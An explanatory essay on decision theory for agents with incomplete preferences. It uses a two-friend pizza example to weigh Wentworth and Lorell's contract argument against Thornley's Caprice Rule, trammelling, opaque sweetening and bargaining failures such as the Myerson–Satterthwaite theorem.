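One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that the same reasoning would protect circular preferences. An agent that keeps paying to trade its way back to where it started gets what it prefers at every step, and if it never considers the whole series of trades, it has no reason to stop. The reader suggested that such agents are rare because something outside them penalises their losses. If that is right, the second half of Thornley's dilemma shows only that short-sighted agents won't correct themselves, and another process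 might still correct them.

Wentworth and Lorell rely on such a process when they let a designer, evolution or training shape the agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that this could happen and calls the result "cool", but says it doesn't vindicate the usual coherence argument. That argument was supposed to show that advanced agents would notice their own losses and become utility maximisers, whoever designed them, whereas a designer who can choose an agent's preferences can also choose to leave them incomplete.

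Thornley adds that completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent may not help it. Suppose the agent might visit either of two restaurants, and must choose between mushroom and anchovy in both. At the first, if it takes anchovy, it can then swap it for pepperoni. At the second, if it takes mushroom, it can then swap it for the caper pizza, which both friends like slightly more than anchovy but John likes less than mushroom. The agent follows a dominated strategy if it takes mushroom at the first restaurant or anchovy at the second.

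If the restaurants are equally likely and the agent takes mushroom with probability p, the probability of a dominated strategy is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Making the agent always choose mushroom, or always choose anchovy, therefore changes nothing. If the first restaurant has a probability of 60%, making the agent always choose anchovy reduces the probability of a dominated strategy to 40%, but no choice of p can reduce it further. Thornley concludes that the designer must expect some money pumps more than others, and that even then it would do better to give the agent foresight.

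This example is weaker than it looks, because the commitment covers only the first choice. Suppose the restaurants are equally likely, the friends toss a coin between mushroom and anchovy, and they can also sign a contract about the second choice. David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, and John gives up his on swaps from mushroom to caper:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up |
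|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1/4 |
| Anchovy | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Caper | 0 | 1/4 |

The contract moves a quarter of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and a quarter from anchovy to caper. Both friends prefer each of these changes, even though the probability of a dominated strategy is still one half. The contract also removes the strong incompleteness, since they now prefer either pepperoni or caper to either mushroom or anchovy. So Wentworth and Lorell's result still holds in this example, and the probability of a dominated strategy is a poor measure of what a contract achieves. Thornley himself notes that minimising this probability isn't always best, because some losses are much larger than others.

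He makes a stronger point when he says that commitments help any short-sighted agent, whether or not its preferences have gaps. Suppose John is choosing a pizza for himself in the sweetening tree. His preferences are complete, but if he considers only the next swap, he will refuse to give up mushroom for anchovy and so miss the pepperoni. So completing the friends' preferences to match John's ranking would not have helped them either. The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* works because it produces a completion that suits the offers the friends can expect.

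A designer that cares about results would presumably also favour foresight. The reader who raised the point about circular preferences said it "feels weird" to imagine an agent optimised to avoid dominated strategies but not to look ahead. Looking ahead takes effort, though, and following a simple habit may take less than working out every series of trades. Wentworth's main objection to the Caprice Rule is instead that even an agent that looks ahead may not know which trades it will be offered.

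### Does the agent complete its preferences by choosing?

Another reply to Thornley is that the Caprice Rule also completes an agent's preferences, but more slowly than a contract would. Whenever the agent chooses between options it doesn't rank, the choice restricts what it can do later, much as a new preference would. On this view, the agent doesn't need a contract because it is already completing its preferences one decision at a time.

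Thornley conceded part of this but replied that the agent would have complete preferences only after choosing among a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. The worry is about what Petersen calls "trammelling", the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

His analysis uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the ones they make mandatory and the ones the agent actually makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we can infer that her preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. Petersen, writing with Eric Chen, gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it was free to choose either at the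 start, and it has not come to prefer hay.

They argue that the same is true of any agent that knows its decision tree, or knows how likely each possible tree is. Its plan already covers every situation it might face, so following the plan adds no restrictions beyond those present when it chose. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

He also proves results for agents that meet possibilities they had never considered. No trammelling occurs if the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, though new outcomes can cause some. Suppose John and David believe they are choosing once, between pepperoni and anchovy, and take the anchovy. The waiter then unexpectedly offers to swap it for mushroom. They have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, but they have already turned down pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom,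 so their earlier choice now requires them to keep the anchovy.

Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose we can divide the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class, but none in different classes. Then the agent remains free to choose between the best options of different classes, however many surprises it meets. If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy were the only pizzas, mushroom and pepperoni would form one class and anchovy the other. The friends might lose their freedom to choose mushroom, but they could always choose either pepperoni or anchovy if both were available.

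Few ordinary gaps fit this pattern. The friends prefer sausage to all three of these pizzas, so the classes no longer exist once sausage is on the menu. The woman choosing between a job abroad and staying near her family doesn't fit the pattern either, because a large enough raise closes her gap. The limit applies only where no improvement, however large, would close the gap. Petersen has a more modest result for other agents with transitive preferences. If such an agent has gaps between all the options now available, and could never get anything else that it prefers to any of them, its choice between them stays open.

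Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The trammelling still happens, but all at once. For example, if the friends choose the plan that ends with pepperoni in the sweetening tree, they act as if they preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, which is the ranking the contract gave them. The fact that a different plan was also permissible matters little to someone who cares about how an agent behaves.

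Petersen replied that one choice doesn't let us predict the next. An agent that picks anchovy from a menu of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy may pick pepperoni if it sees the same menu again, which it would not do if it had come to prefer anchovy. Wentworth then asked whether a gap would show in a capable agent's behaviour, so that the agent would refuse to pay to cross the gap in either direction but would still pay for improvements on each side of it. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet proved that an agent would behave this way while also meeting the other requirements of Thornley's shutdown design.

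Another reader argued the point using the sweetening tree. John and David have a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy, but when they look ahead, they always swap mushroom for anchovy because the swap gives them access to pepperoni. Petersen answered that anchovy and pepperoni both remain permissible as final results, so the friends' preferences have not become complete. Both claims are correct. An agent that plans ahead keeps the gap between its possible final results, but it will still swap between options that have a gap when the swap can lead to something better.

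## What if future trades are uncertain or irreversible?

In the sweetening tree, John and David know that if they trade their mushroom pizza for anchovy, someone will then offer them pepperoni. Traders rarely know that much about future offers. If the second offer may never come, giving up the mushroom pizza is a gamble, and a contract that commits the friends to that gamble may not suit them both.

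### A swap that may lead nowhere

Suppose the friends have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. If they do, someone will then offer them pepperoni for the anchovy with probability b. They consider a binding deal in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The deal would bring them pepperoni with probability b and anchovy otherwise, so their expected utilities are:

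David: 2b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − b, compared with 1 for keeping the mushroom pizza

John: 3b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 2b, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom pizza

David gains whatever b is, but John gains only if b is more than 1/2.

Randomising the deal doesn't help. If David gives up his veto only with probability q, John expects 1 + 2bq, which is even less than if David gave it up for certain. If John also gives up his own veto only with some probability, he just makes a bad deal less often. So when b is below 1/2, the friends' preferences are strongly incomplete, but no contract about these two swaps benefits both of them.

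This is a counterexample to the first step of Wentworth and Lorell's proof, which adjusts the two probabilities until anchovy is as frequent as it was without a contract. Here, the friends never have anchovy without a contract because of their vetoes. If a deal makes them accept anchovy, they could end up with it unless b is 1, so the only way to bring its frequency back to zero is to cancel the deal. The proof requires David's concession alone to make anchovy less frequent, which is possible only if the friends sometimes have anchovy without a contract.

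When b is between 1/2 and 1, the deal benefits both friends but makes anchovy more frequent, so whether John accepts depends on exactly how much he likes each pizza. If mushroom were worth 2.9 to him instead of 2, b would have to be more than 0.95 for him to accept.

An improving contract reappears if the friends sometimes start with anchovy. Suppose they sign before they know which pizza the restaurant will bring. It will be mushroom with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4, and b is also 1/4. David gives up his veto completely, and John gives up his with probability 1/9:

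| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 9/12 | 8/12 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1/12 |
| Anchovy | 3/12 | 3/12 |

Each friend gains 1/12, even though b is far below 1/2. John can accept the poor odds on his side of the contract because David's concession helps him whenever they start with anchovy. But they have to sign before they know which pizza they will start with, because John has nothing to gain once he knows it is mushroom.

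If the friends start with anchovy with probability s, a contract of this kind moves a probability of

s × b/(1 − b)

from mushroom to pepperoni, as long as s and b add up to no more than 1. If they start with anchovy only one time in a hundred and b is 1/4, this is a third of one per cent. A contract still exists, but it is hardly worth the trouble of writing.

Thornley's example of the two equally likely restaurants also fits this pattern. If the friends toss a coin between mushroom and anchovy and keep their later vetoes, John expects 1.5 and David 2. Always choosing mushroom would give John 2 and David 1, while always choosing anchovy would give John 1 and David 3. A commitment about the first choice, which leaves the probability of a dominated strategy at 0.5, would therefore make one of them worse off. The contract about the later swaps benefits both because the coin already selects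 each pizza half the time.

### Trades that cannot happen

If the friends can never trade the anchovy pizza for anything else, b is zero. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* made the same point with another example. Suppose John would rather be free than in prison, and rather be in prison than dead. David also wants John to be free, but if only one of them can live, each wants to be the survivor. As a pair, they prefer "John free, David dead" to "John in prison, David dead", but have a gap between each of these and "John dead, David alive".

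These preferences are strongly incomplete, and "John dead, David alive" takes the place of anchovy. A contract like the one about pizza would require accepting swaps from John's imprisonment to his death, and from his death to his freedom. Neither swap will ever be available, because each would have to bring John or David back to life.

A second reader replied that the obstacle is zero probability, whether or not anything is permanent. If John and David know that nobody will ever offer them pepperoni for anchovy, they are in the same position. The reader added that their trading policy is then no longer strongly incomplete in practice. Since they will never face the offer, we can describe them as willing to accept it, and nothing they do will contradict that description.

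Wentworth agreed that zero-probability trades can make his argument fail when choices are irreversible. He said a weaker version still holds, because adding a preference that the friends never act on doesn't make them worse off, so they are indifferent between their original preferences and the completed ones.

The weaker version also covers the friends who start with mushroom when b is below 1/2. Since they never have anchovy, David can give up his vetoes on swapping anchovy for pepperoni and for mushroom without losing anything, and the pair then has John's ranking. But the original argument was that an agent with gaps in its preferences has something to gain by filling them, whereas an indifferent agent has no reason to fill them. David would also regret giving up his vetoes if the friends ever did have an anchovy pizza.

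Wentworth suspects many counterexamples work only because they use small decision trees, which implicitly give most trades a probability of zero. He expects the problem to matter much less in a larger world with many opportunities to trade. The example of the restaurant that sometimes brings anchovy supports his view, since a modest chance of starting elsewhere was enough to make a contract worthwhile. His argument is more convincing for markets, where people make similar trades every day, than for choices they make only once. The reader who raised the life-and-death case thought that irreversible choices between incomparable options are common, such as how to live and what kind of society to live in.

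People can also make a deal before they take the irreversible step. A third reader suggested replacing "John is dead" with "John dies tomorrow" and trading today. The first reader had imagined John and David slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat might come and rescue only one of them. Neither would agree to the other's rescue, so the reader expected one to kill the other. But they could toss a coin for the place on the boat before it arrives. If they are evenly matched, each has the same chance of surviving as in a fight, without the risk that the winner is badly hurt. The contract would then work even though death is irreversible, provided that the loser keeps to it.

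### Is it a mistake to keep the mushroom pizza?

Wentworth's objection to the Caprice Rule applies here, since the friends don't know whether they will be able to trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Thornley replied that the agent can decide in advance whether it would accept that trade, and treat the first swap as a lottery. If it would accept, the lottery gives pepperoni with probability b and anchovy otherwise. For an agent with John's and David's utility functions, the rule then has the same threshold as the contract, b = 1/2. At or above this threshold, the lottery is at least as good as mushroom on both functions and better on David's, so the agent must not keep the mushroom pizza. Below it, the agent has a gap between the lottery and mushroom and may choose either.

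The same method works for larger trees, if the agent starts from the last choices and works back. Its forecasts may be wrong, but as with a short-sighted agent, a loss it doesn't notice won't change its preferences. Bradley describes Martin Peterson's view that giving up a sure gain is irrational even if the agent did not foresee the later choice. Bradley gives this view little weight, because it isn't clear when we should expect consistency over time from an agent that doesn't know what it will be offered.

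Jeremy Gillen, another reader who commented on the post, thought that keeping the mushroom pizza was a mistake even when the agent is unsure of the later offer. His argument compares the results of the two plans in each possible situation, which decision theorists call a state:

| Plan | Pepperoni offer comes | No offer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mushroom | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| Swap, and take pepperoni if offered | Pepperoni | Anchovy |

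If the offer comes, the friends do better by swapping. If it doesn't, they end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, and they have a gap between those two. So however small b is, swapping never gives them a pizza they rank lower, and it may give them one they rank higher. Gillen also thought that an agent left with the mushroom pizza would regret not having reached the pepperoni.

Thornley's answer separates two relations that are easy to confuse:

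- One option **statewise dominates** another if its outcome ranks at least as high in every state, and higher in at least one.
- One option **statewise pseudodominates** another if, in every state, its outcome either ranks at least as high or has a gap with the other's outcome, and it ranks higher in at least one state.

He accepts that a capable agent will avoid an option that another statewise dominates, since the other option is then at least as good in every way the agent cares about. But swapping only pseudodominates keeping the mushroom pizza. If no offer comes, John gets 1 instead of 2, and the gap in the pair's preferences does not cancel his loss.

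The difference is clearer when b is small. Suppose the woman who has a gap between staying near her family and a job abroad can either accept the job now or choose a lottery with a 10% chance of the same job with a small raise and a 90% chance of staying. The lottery pseudodominates the job. But on average it gives her 7.6 for love and 4.45 for money, whereas the job gives her 4 and 8. If she gives love a weight of 0.6, the lottery scores 6.34 and the job 5.6. If she gives it 0.4, the job scores 6.4 and the lottery 5.71. It would be strange if a small chance of a small raise determined her choice.

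Thornley's other reason is that a principle against pseudodominated options leads to circular preferences. Gillen suspected that the circle arose only because Thornley changed the states from one comparison to the next. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a version with the same three equally likely states throughout. With pizzas, it looks like this:

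| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Second | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

The first gamble gives a better pizza than the second in state 1, with a gap in the other two states. In the same way, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. An agent that followed the principle would keep paying to trade around this cycle forever, although all three gambles give each pizza a probability of 1/3. John and David, who each value all three gambles at 2, would not pay for any of these trades.

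Gillen's objection does succeed against an agent that chooses carelessly at random. Suppose b is 1/4. The agent tosses a coin and either keeps the mushroom pizza or swaps it for anchovy and keeps that whatever happens. The Caprice Rule allows both plans. But the agent could instead swap with probability 2/3 and always accept pepperoni. It would still finish with anchovy half the time, but its chance of pepperoni would rise from 0 to 1/6 and its chance of mushroom would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Someone could charge the agent for making this change.

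Gillen proposed a similar money pump but later withdrew it as an objection to the Caprice Rule. He came to think that an agent following the rule chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing itself. That is right if the agent treats its coin tosses as part of the plan and also compares randomised plans. The agent can then avoid this loss, and it may still keep the mushroom pizza for certain, since no other plan gives John as much.

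### Opaque sweetening

Gillen compared the plans' outcomes in each possible state, whereas the argument for the contract is based on each outcome's overall probability under each plan. These methods can give different answers when an agent's preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening.

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who prefers neither of two items to the other, even when a dollar is added to one of them. A coin toss determines which item goes into each of two closed boxes, and a dollar is then added to the box on the right. Hare asks whether the person must take that box.

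We can build a similar case with the caper pizza, which both friends like slightly more than anchovy but John likes less than mushroom:

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Right | Caper | Pepperoni |

However the coin lands, the friends have a gap between the pizzas in the two boxes. The right box gives them an even chance of caper or pepperoni, and the left box gives them an even chance of anchovy or mushroom. But John and David would both choose the right box, because it is worth more than 2 to John and more than 2.5 to David, while the left box is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David.

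Their contract works in the same way. In the first case, with two equally likely offers, it changes the result in only two of the nine sequences, and both times the pair has a gap between the old pizza and the new one. The contract improves the pair's odds, but it doesn't bring them a pizza they prefer in any sequence. So *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that an agent with gaps should take the right box. Two friends who each maximise expected utility will agree, but a single agent with gaps might not.

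Hare leans towards requiring the right box, and developed a theory called prospectism to explain why. Prospectism permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks pepperoni above mushroom and caper above anchovy, so for any utility function u that fits one,

½u(caper) + ½u(pepperoni) > ½u(anchovy) + ½u(mushroom)

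and the left box is never permissible.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject this. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits any option whose outcome is no worse than the alternatives' in every state. It permits the left box. One argument for their view, which Hare himself found powerful, is that whatever you saw if you looked inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them. Since you already know this, it seems permissible to have no preference now.

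Hare also argued that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and that there is no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that taking the dollar may mean losing something of great value. They also point out that prospectism depends on exact odds. Suppose the friends roll a die instead of tossing a coin, and the left box holds mushroom with probability 5/6 and anchovy with 1/6, while the right box holds caper with probability 5/6 and pepperoni with 1/6. Prospectism now permits either box, although the gaps are the same. But if there were only one box, the friends should take any free improvement to it, whatever the odds.

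The left box is now worth 11/6 to John, and the right box is worth only slightly more than 8/6 because he would probably get caper from it. David still prefers the right box. The friends disagree about the boxes themselves, so a theory that includes the odds should imply a gap.

Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, that an agent must choose a competitive option if some of the others aren't competitive. This comes close to Gillen's argument. In Bales and colleagues' example, one option gives the better version of an item for certain, and the other gives either the worse version or something incomparable. With pizzas, the choice could be between a certain pepperoni and a gamble between mushroom and anchovy. At even odds, the pepperoni seems the only sensible choice, and the friends would agree to it, since David values both options at 2 and John prefers the pepperoni.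 But if the chance of anchovy is 90%, the gamble is worth 2.8 to David, and the friends no longer agree.

Competitiveness also has a drawback. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers a version of it for preferences. This Never Worse Principle says that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with preferential gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle. Such agents already face a money pump because their preferences are incomplete, but Doody considers the money pump for intransitive preferences more serious.

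According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, prospectism also has a problem, because it sometimes requires an option that can't turn out better than another and may turn out worse. Suppose the coin has a 1% chance of landing on its edge, in which case the left box holds pepperoni and the right box mushroom. The left box is now better in one state and never worse, yet prospectism requires the right box because its overall odds are much better. Francis and Gustafsson reply that if doing better in one state could outweigh everything in the states with gaps, it would be a reason to prefer the left box as well as a reason to permit choosing it. That would bring back the circle of three gambles.

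Francis and Gustafsson defend the right box with a principle called stochastic dominance. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to give something ranked at least as high as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) had already argued that the principle applies to agents with gaps in their preferences.

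The first reply is that we should not always defer to what we would think if we knew everything. Suppose a coin has been flipped. One box holds pepperoni if it landed heads and mushroom if it landed tails, and another box holds the reverse. You would not be indifferent between the boxes if you knew how the coin had landed, but you should be indifferent now. So anyone who uses this argument for the left box must explain why we should defer to a lack of preference but not to a lack of indifference.

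Their positive argument starts from cases without gaps. Both friends like cheese less than mushroom or anchovy, so it shouldn't matter to them which of two equally likely states brings the cheese and which brings the better pizza. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| Second | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom |
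| Third | Anchovy | Cheese | Mushroom |
| Fourth | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |

1. Each gamble differs from the one before only in that cheese has changed places with another pizza, so the agent should be indifferent between them.
2. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth.
3. Both of these give cheese in state 3. The sure-thing principle allows the agent to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. So it shouldn't matter whether heads brings mushroom and tails anchovy, or the other way round.
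4. The agent should therefore be indifferent between the left box and a reversed left box, with anchovy on heads and mushroom on tails. The right box has a better pizza than the reversed box in both states, so the agent should prefer it to the left box too.

One might object that the first step assumes most of what Francis and Gustafsson want to prove. They answer that this step concerns only outcomes the agent can fully compare, and that anyone who rejects it would have to abandon almost all reasoning from probabilities. A defender of Competitiveness could reject transitivity instead. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational, but they still find it more compelling than the principle that permits the left box.

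*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* and Francis and Gustafsson's paper do not cover every possible response, and each has a drawback. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints. On balance, stochastic dominance seems the better principle to keep, since the alternative lets an agent turn down better odds merely because of which pizza it would get in which state.

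Stochastic dominance also supports the contract wherever its only effect is to move probability from mushroom to pepperoni. But it gives the friends no reason to swap when they already have the mushroom pizza and the pepperoni offer is uncertain. Keeping the pizza guarantees something at least as good as mushroom, whereas swapping does so only with probability b. They would then need to weigh John's possible loss against the possible gains, and when b is below 1/2, the swap lowers John's expected utility.

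## What can stop subagents from making or keeping a contract?

Even when a contract would benefit both John and David, they have to agree on its terms and stick to it. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that subagents can end up with a dominated arrangement if bargaining fails, but they don't examine how often it would fail. Bargaining between people often fails, for reasons that economists have studied in detail. Whether subagents face the same problems depends on what they know about each other and on whether anything can hold them to a contract.

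### The cost of bargaining

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase explained why free bargaining should lead to efficient results. In his example, cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Suppose the crops are worth $50, and the rancher could spend $30 to move the herd and prevent the damage. If the law makes him pay for the crops, he moves the herd. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $40 to move it, and both are better off. The herd moves in either case, and the law affects only who pays.

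Economists call this result the Coase theorem. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, it requires that each side's rights be well defined and that bargaining cost nothing. John and David's vetoes meet the first condition, because each friend knows exactly which swaps he can block. Their contract is a trade in these rights, much like the farmer's payment to the rancher.

The second condition rarely holds. If negotiating costs the farmer and the rancher a total of $25, a deal that saves them $20 isn't worth making, and the cattle stay where they are unless the law makes the rancher pay. In his Nobel lecture, Coase complained that economists had neglected the institutions that govern how people exchange things.

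In the first pizza case, with three equally likely toppings, the contract is worth 1/9 to each friend. If negotiating it would make either of them worse off by more than that, they should skip the contract and eat. Refusing is then not a dominated strategy, because negotiating and signing the contract would not benefit them both. But a contract for every future dinner may be no harder to negotiate than one for tonight. Even if each friend loses 1 by negotiating, as much as the difference between pepperoni and mushroom, the gains make up for it after nine dinners. The burden of bargaining should therefore leave more gaps in choices that people face once, such as a career, than in choices they face every week.

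The contract may also be hard to write. With five toppings and ten offers, there are nearly ten million possible sequences of offers. The friends can use a single ranking of the toppings to respond to all of them, which keeps the contract short. But if each pizza's trade value changes over time, they need a policy that covers many more circumstances, and they will probably leave some out.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what to do in some circumstances. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in those circumstances. John and David similarly keep their vetoes over anything their contract doesn't cover. If the restaurant introduces a pizza that isn't in the contract, either friend can still block it, so their joint preferences can have new gaps.

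A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* raised a related problem. Subagents may care about the bargaining itself or about how the contract uses chance. Suppose John dislikes leaving his dinner to a coin toss. In the case with uneven offers, he gains only 1/16 from the contract in which David tosses a coin, so even a mild dislike could make him refuse. If the friends eat together often, they can avoid the coin by having David give up his veto at every second dinner. A dislike of negotiating is harder to work around, since any contract takes some negotiation.

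Inside a single agent, these costs could be very small or very large. A programmer can change a software rule in a few seconds, but a person who tries to settle exactly how much money a point of love is worth may spend years on it and find the exercise distasteful.

### Dividing the gains

In the case with uneven offers, if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability q, David gains (1 − q)/8 and John gains (4q − 1)/16. Both gain at any q between 1/4 and 1, but David prefers a lower q and John a higher one.

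The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. The two sides should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
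- Changing the scale or zero point of either side's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen doesn't change the deal either.

The third condition is useful here because the friends have no common scale for their utilities. If John doubled all his utilities, the product would double for every deal, and the same deal would still have the highest product.

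For John and David, the product is

(1 − q)/8 × (4q − 1)/16 = (−4q² + 5q − 1)/128

The slope of the top line is 5 − 8q, so the product is largest at q = 5/8, where David gains 3/64 and John gains 6/64. Each gets half of what he would gain if he set q himself and left the other with no gain. David would then gain 6/64 at q = 1/4, and John would gain 12/64 at q = 1. Tossing a coin for the right to set q would give them the same expected gains as q = 5/8.

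Nothing forces the friends to follow Nash's rule, though. David might hold out for q = 1/2, which leaves the probability of anchovy unchanged, and John might hold out for q = 3/4. Suppose that if only one of them holds out, he gets his way, and if neither does, they settle on 5/8. Their gains, in sixty-fourths, are:

| | John holds out for 3/4 | John is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **David holds out for 1/2** | No deal: both gain 0 | David 4, John 4 |
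| **David is flexible** | David 2, John 8 | David 3, John 6 |

If David thinks John will hold out with probability x, he expects 4(1 − x) from holding out and 2x + 3(1 − x) from being flexible. Holding out is better if x is less than 1/3, and the same threshold applies to John. So if each friend thinks the other will give way with probability above 2/3, both hold out and they lose a deal that would have benefited them both.

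Each friend could try to get his way by making a commitment he can't reverse. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that such a commitment can work as a threat in bargaining. If David irreversibly commits to accepting no more than 1/2, and John learns of this in time, John's best reply is to accept 1/2. But if both friends commit at the same time, neither can back down. Being able to read each other's plans doesn't guarantee a deal either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code and may still fail to coordinate.

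A default would help. If the friends agree that q = 1/2 will apply unless they both choose something else, David will refuse anything higher and John will refuse anything lower, so they get 1/2. They could still argue about the default, but 1/2 has the advantage of not requiring them to know each other's exact utilities.

This kind of breakdown can happen inside one agent only if its parts can make separate demands and refuse to compromise. The love-and-money model has no such parts, but a mind made of competing processes, like the one Minsky described, might well break down in this way.

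### Hiding one's preferences

Nash's rule uses both friends' utilities, so each friend has a reason to lie about his own. Suppose an arbitrator applies the rule but has to rely on what the friends report. David claims that anchovy is worth 4 to him instead of 3, so he appears to lose more by giving it up for pepperoni. His reported gain is then (3 − 4q)/16, and the product of the friends' reported gains is largest at q = 1/2. David's true gain rises from 3/64 to 4/64, and John's falls from 6/64 to 4/64.

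John could exaggerate too, by claiming that he likes mushroom almost as much as pepperoni. But as long as everyone knows how each friend ranks the toppings, they know that q = 1/2 benefits both friends, whatever their exact utilities. So in this case, private information affects how the friends share the gains but need not prevent a deal.

Private information about utilities matters more when a deal benefits both subagents only at certain utilities. Suppose two friends, John and David, have a mushroom pizza, and if they swap it for anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni with probability 0.4. A binding deal to accept both swaps would raise David's expected utility by 1.6 and lower John's by 0.2, so John would refuse without payment. If David could pay him, a deal could benefit both, but John would have a reason to overstate his loss and David to understate his gain.

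Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a buyer and a seller in this position cannot capture all the available gains. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The seller has one indivisible object, and each trader's utility is the value of the object, if he has it, plus his money.
- Each trader knows what the object is worth to him, but knows only the probability distribution of its value to the other.
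- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining rules can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or a trader sometimes has to take part at an expected loss. The theorem covers all bargaining rules because any game the traders might play can be replaced by a coordinator who asks them for their values and then does what they would have done in that game. If a trader could gain by lying to the coordinator, they could also have gained by playing the original game differently. It is therefore enough to study mechanisms in which honest reporting is each trader's best strategy.

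Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any voluntary mechanism without a subsidy, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 50 cents on average when they trade. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average difference would be only about 33 cents, so some trades with small gains have to fail.

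The best mechanism allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 cents higher. If d is the difference between the values, the expected gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

This is 84% of the full 1/6, although only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades take place. For the rest to take place, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 of a dollar, which is as much as all the worthwhile trades are worth in total.

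A simple game achieves this best result. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at 30 cents asks for 45, because a higher price brings him more money if the trade goes through. A buyer who values it at 50 cents offers only about 42, because he wants to pay less. They don't trade, although a trade would have made them 20 cents better off in total.

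The theorem's conclusion can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose the seller values the good at either $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at either $0 or $3, with equal probabilities. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes an efficient mechanism for traders whose willingness to pay depends on their wealth. It sets the probability that each trader gets the good, which is similar to the randomised pizza contract.

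John and David have no money to trade with, so the model in *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) is closer to their situation. Two partners rank three restaurants in opposite orders. Both know the rankings, but neither knows what value the other puts on the middle restaurant, on a scale from 0 for his least favourite to 1 for his favourite. If the partners count equally, they should go to the middle restaurant when their values add up to more than 1.

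Suppose the partners try to follow this rule by reporting their values and tossing a coin between their favourites whenever the total is too low. A partner who values the compromise at 0.6, and thinks the other's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, expects 0.56 if he is honest. If he claims 1, he is certain to get the compromise, which is worth 0.6 to him. A partner whose value is 0.4 does better by claiming 0. Börgers and Postl prove that if values can be anything from 0 to 1, no rule can both make honesty each partner's best strategy and always choose efficiently. Probability takes the place of money in their model, because a partner who wants a better chance of the compromise has to accept a smaller chance of his favourite. They also find that the best workable rules lose surprisingly little efficiency.

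Large committees may be much less likely to agree than small ones. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must agree to pay for a shared project whose cost grows with the size of the group, the probability of agreement can fall towards zero as more people join. A committee whose members have vetoes also needs everyone's agreement, and some preferences need many subagents to represent them.

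### Contracts that reveal information

One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cited Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as a reason to doubt that subagents will always complete their preferences. The reader anticipated the objection that the theorem doesn't allow for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically and could disclose private information on certain conditions. The reader replied that such contracts would probably take a lot of resources to make, so subagents would not always have a reason to make them.

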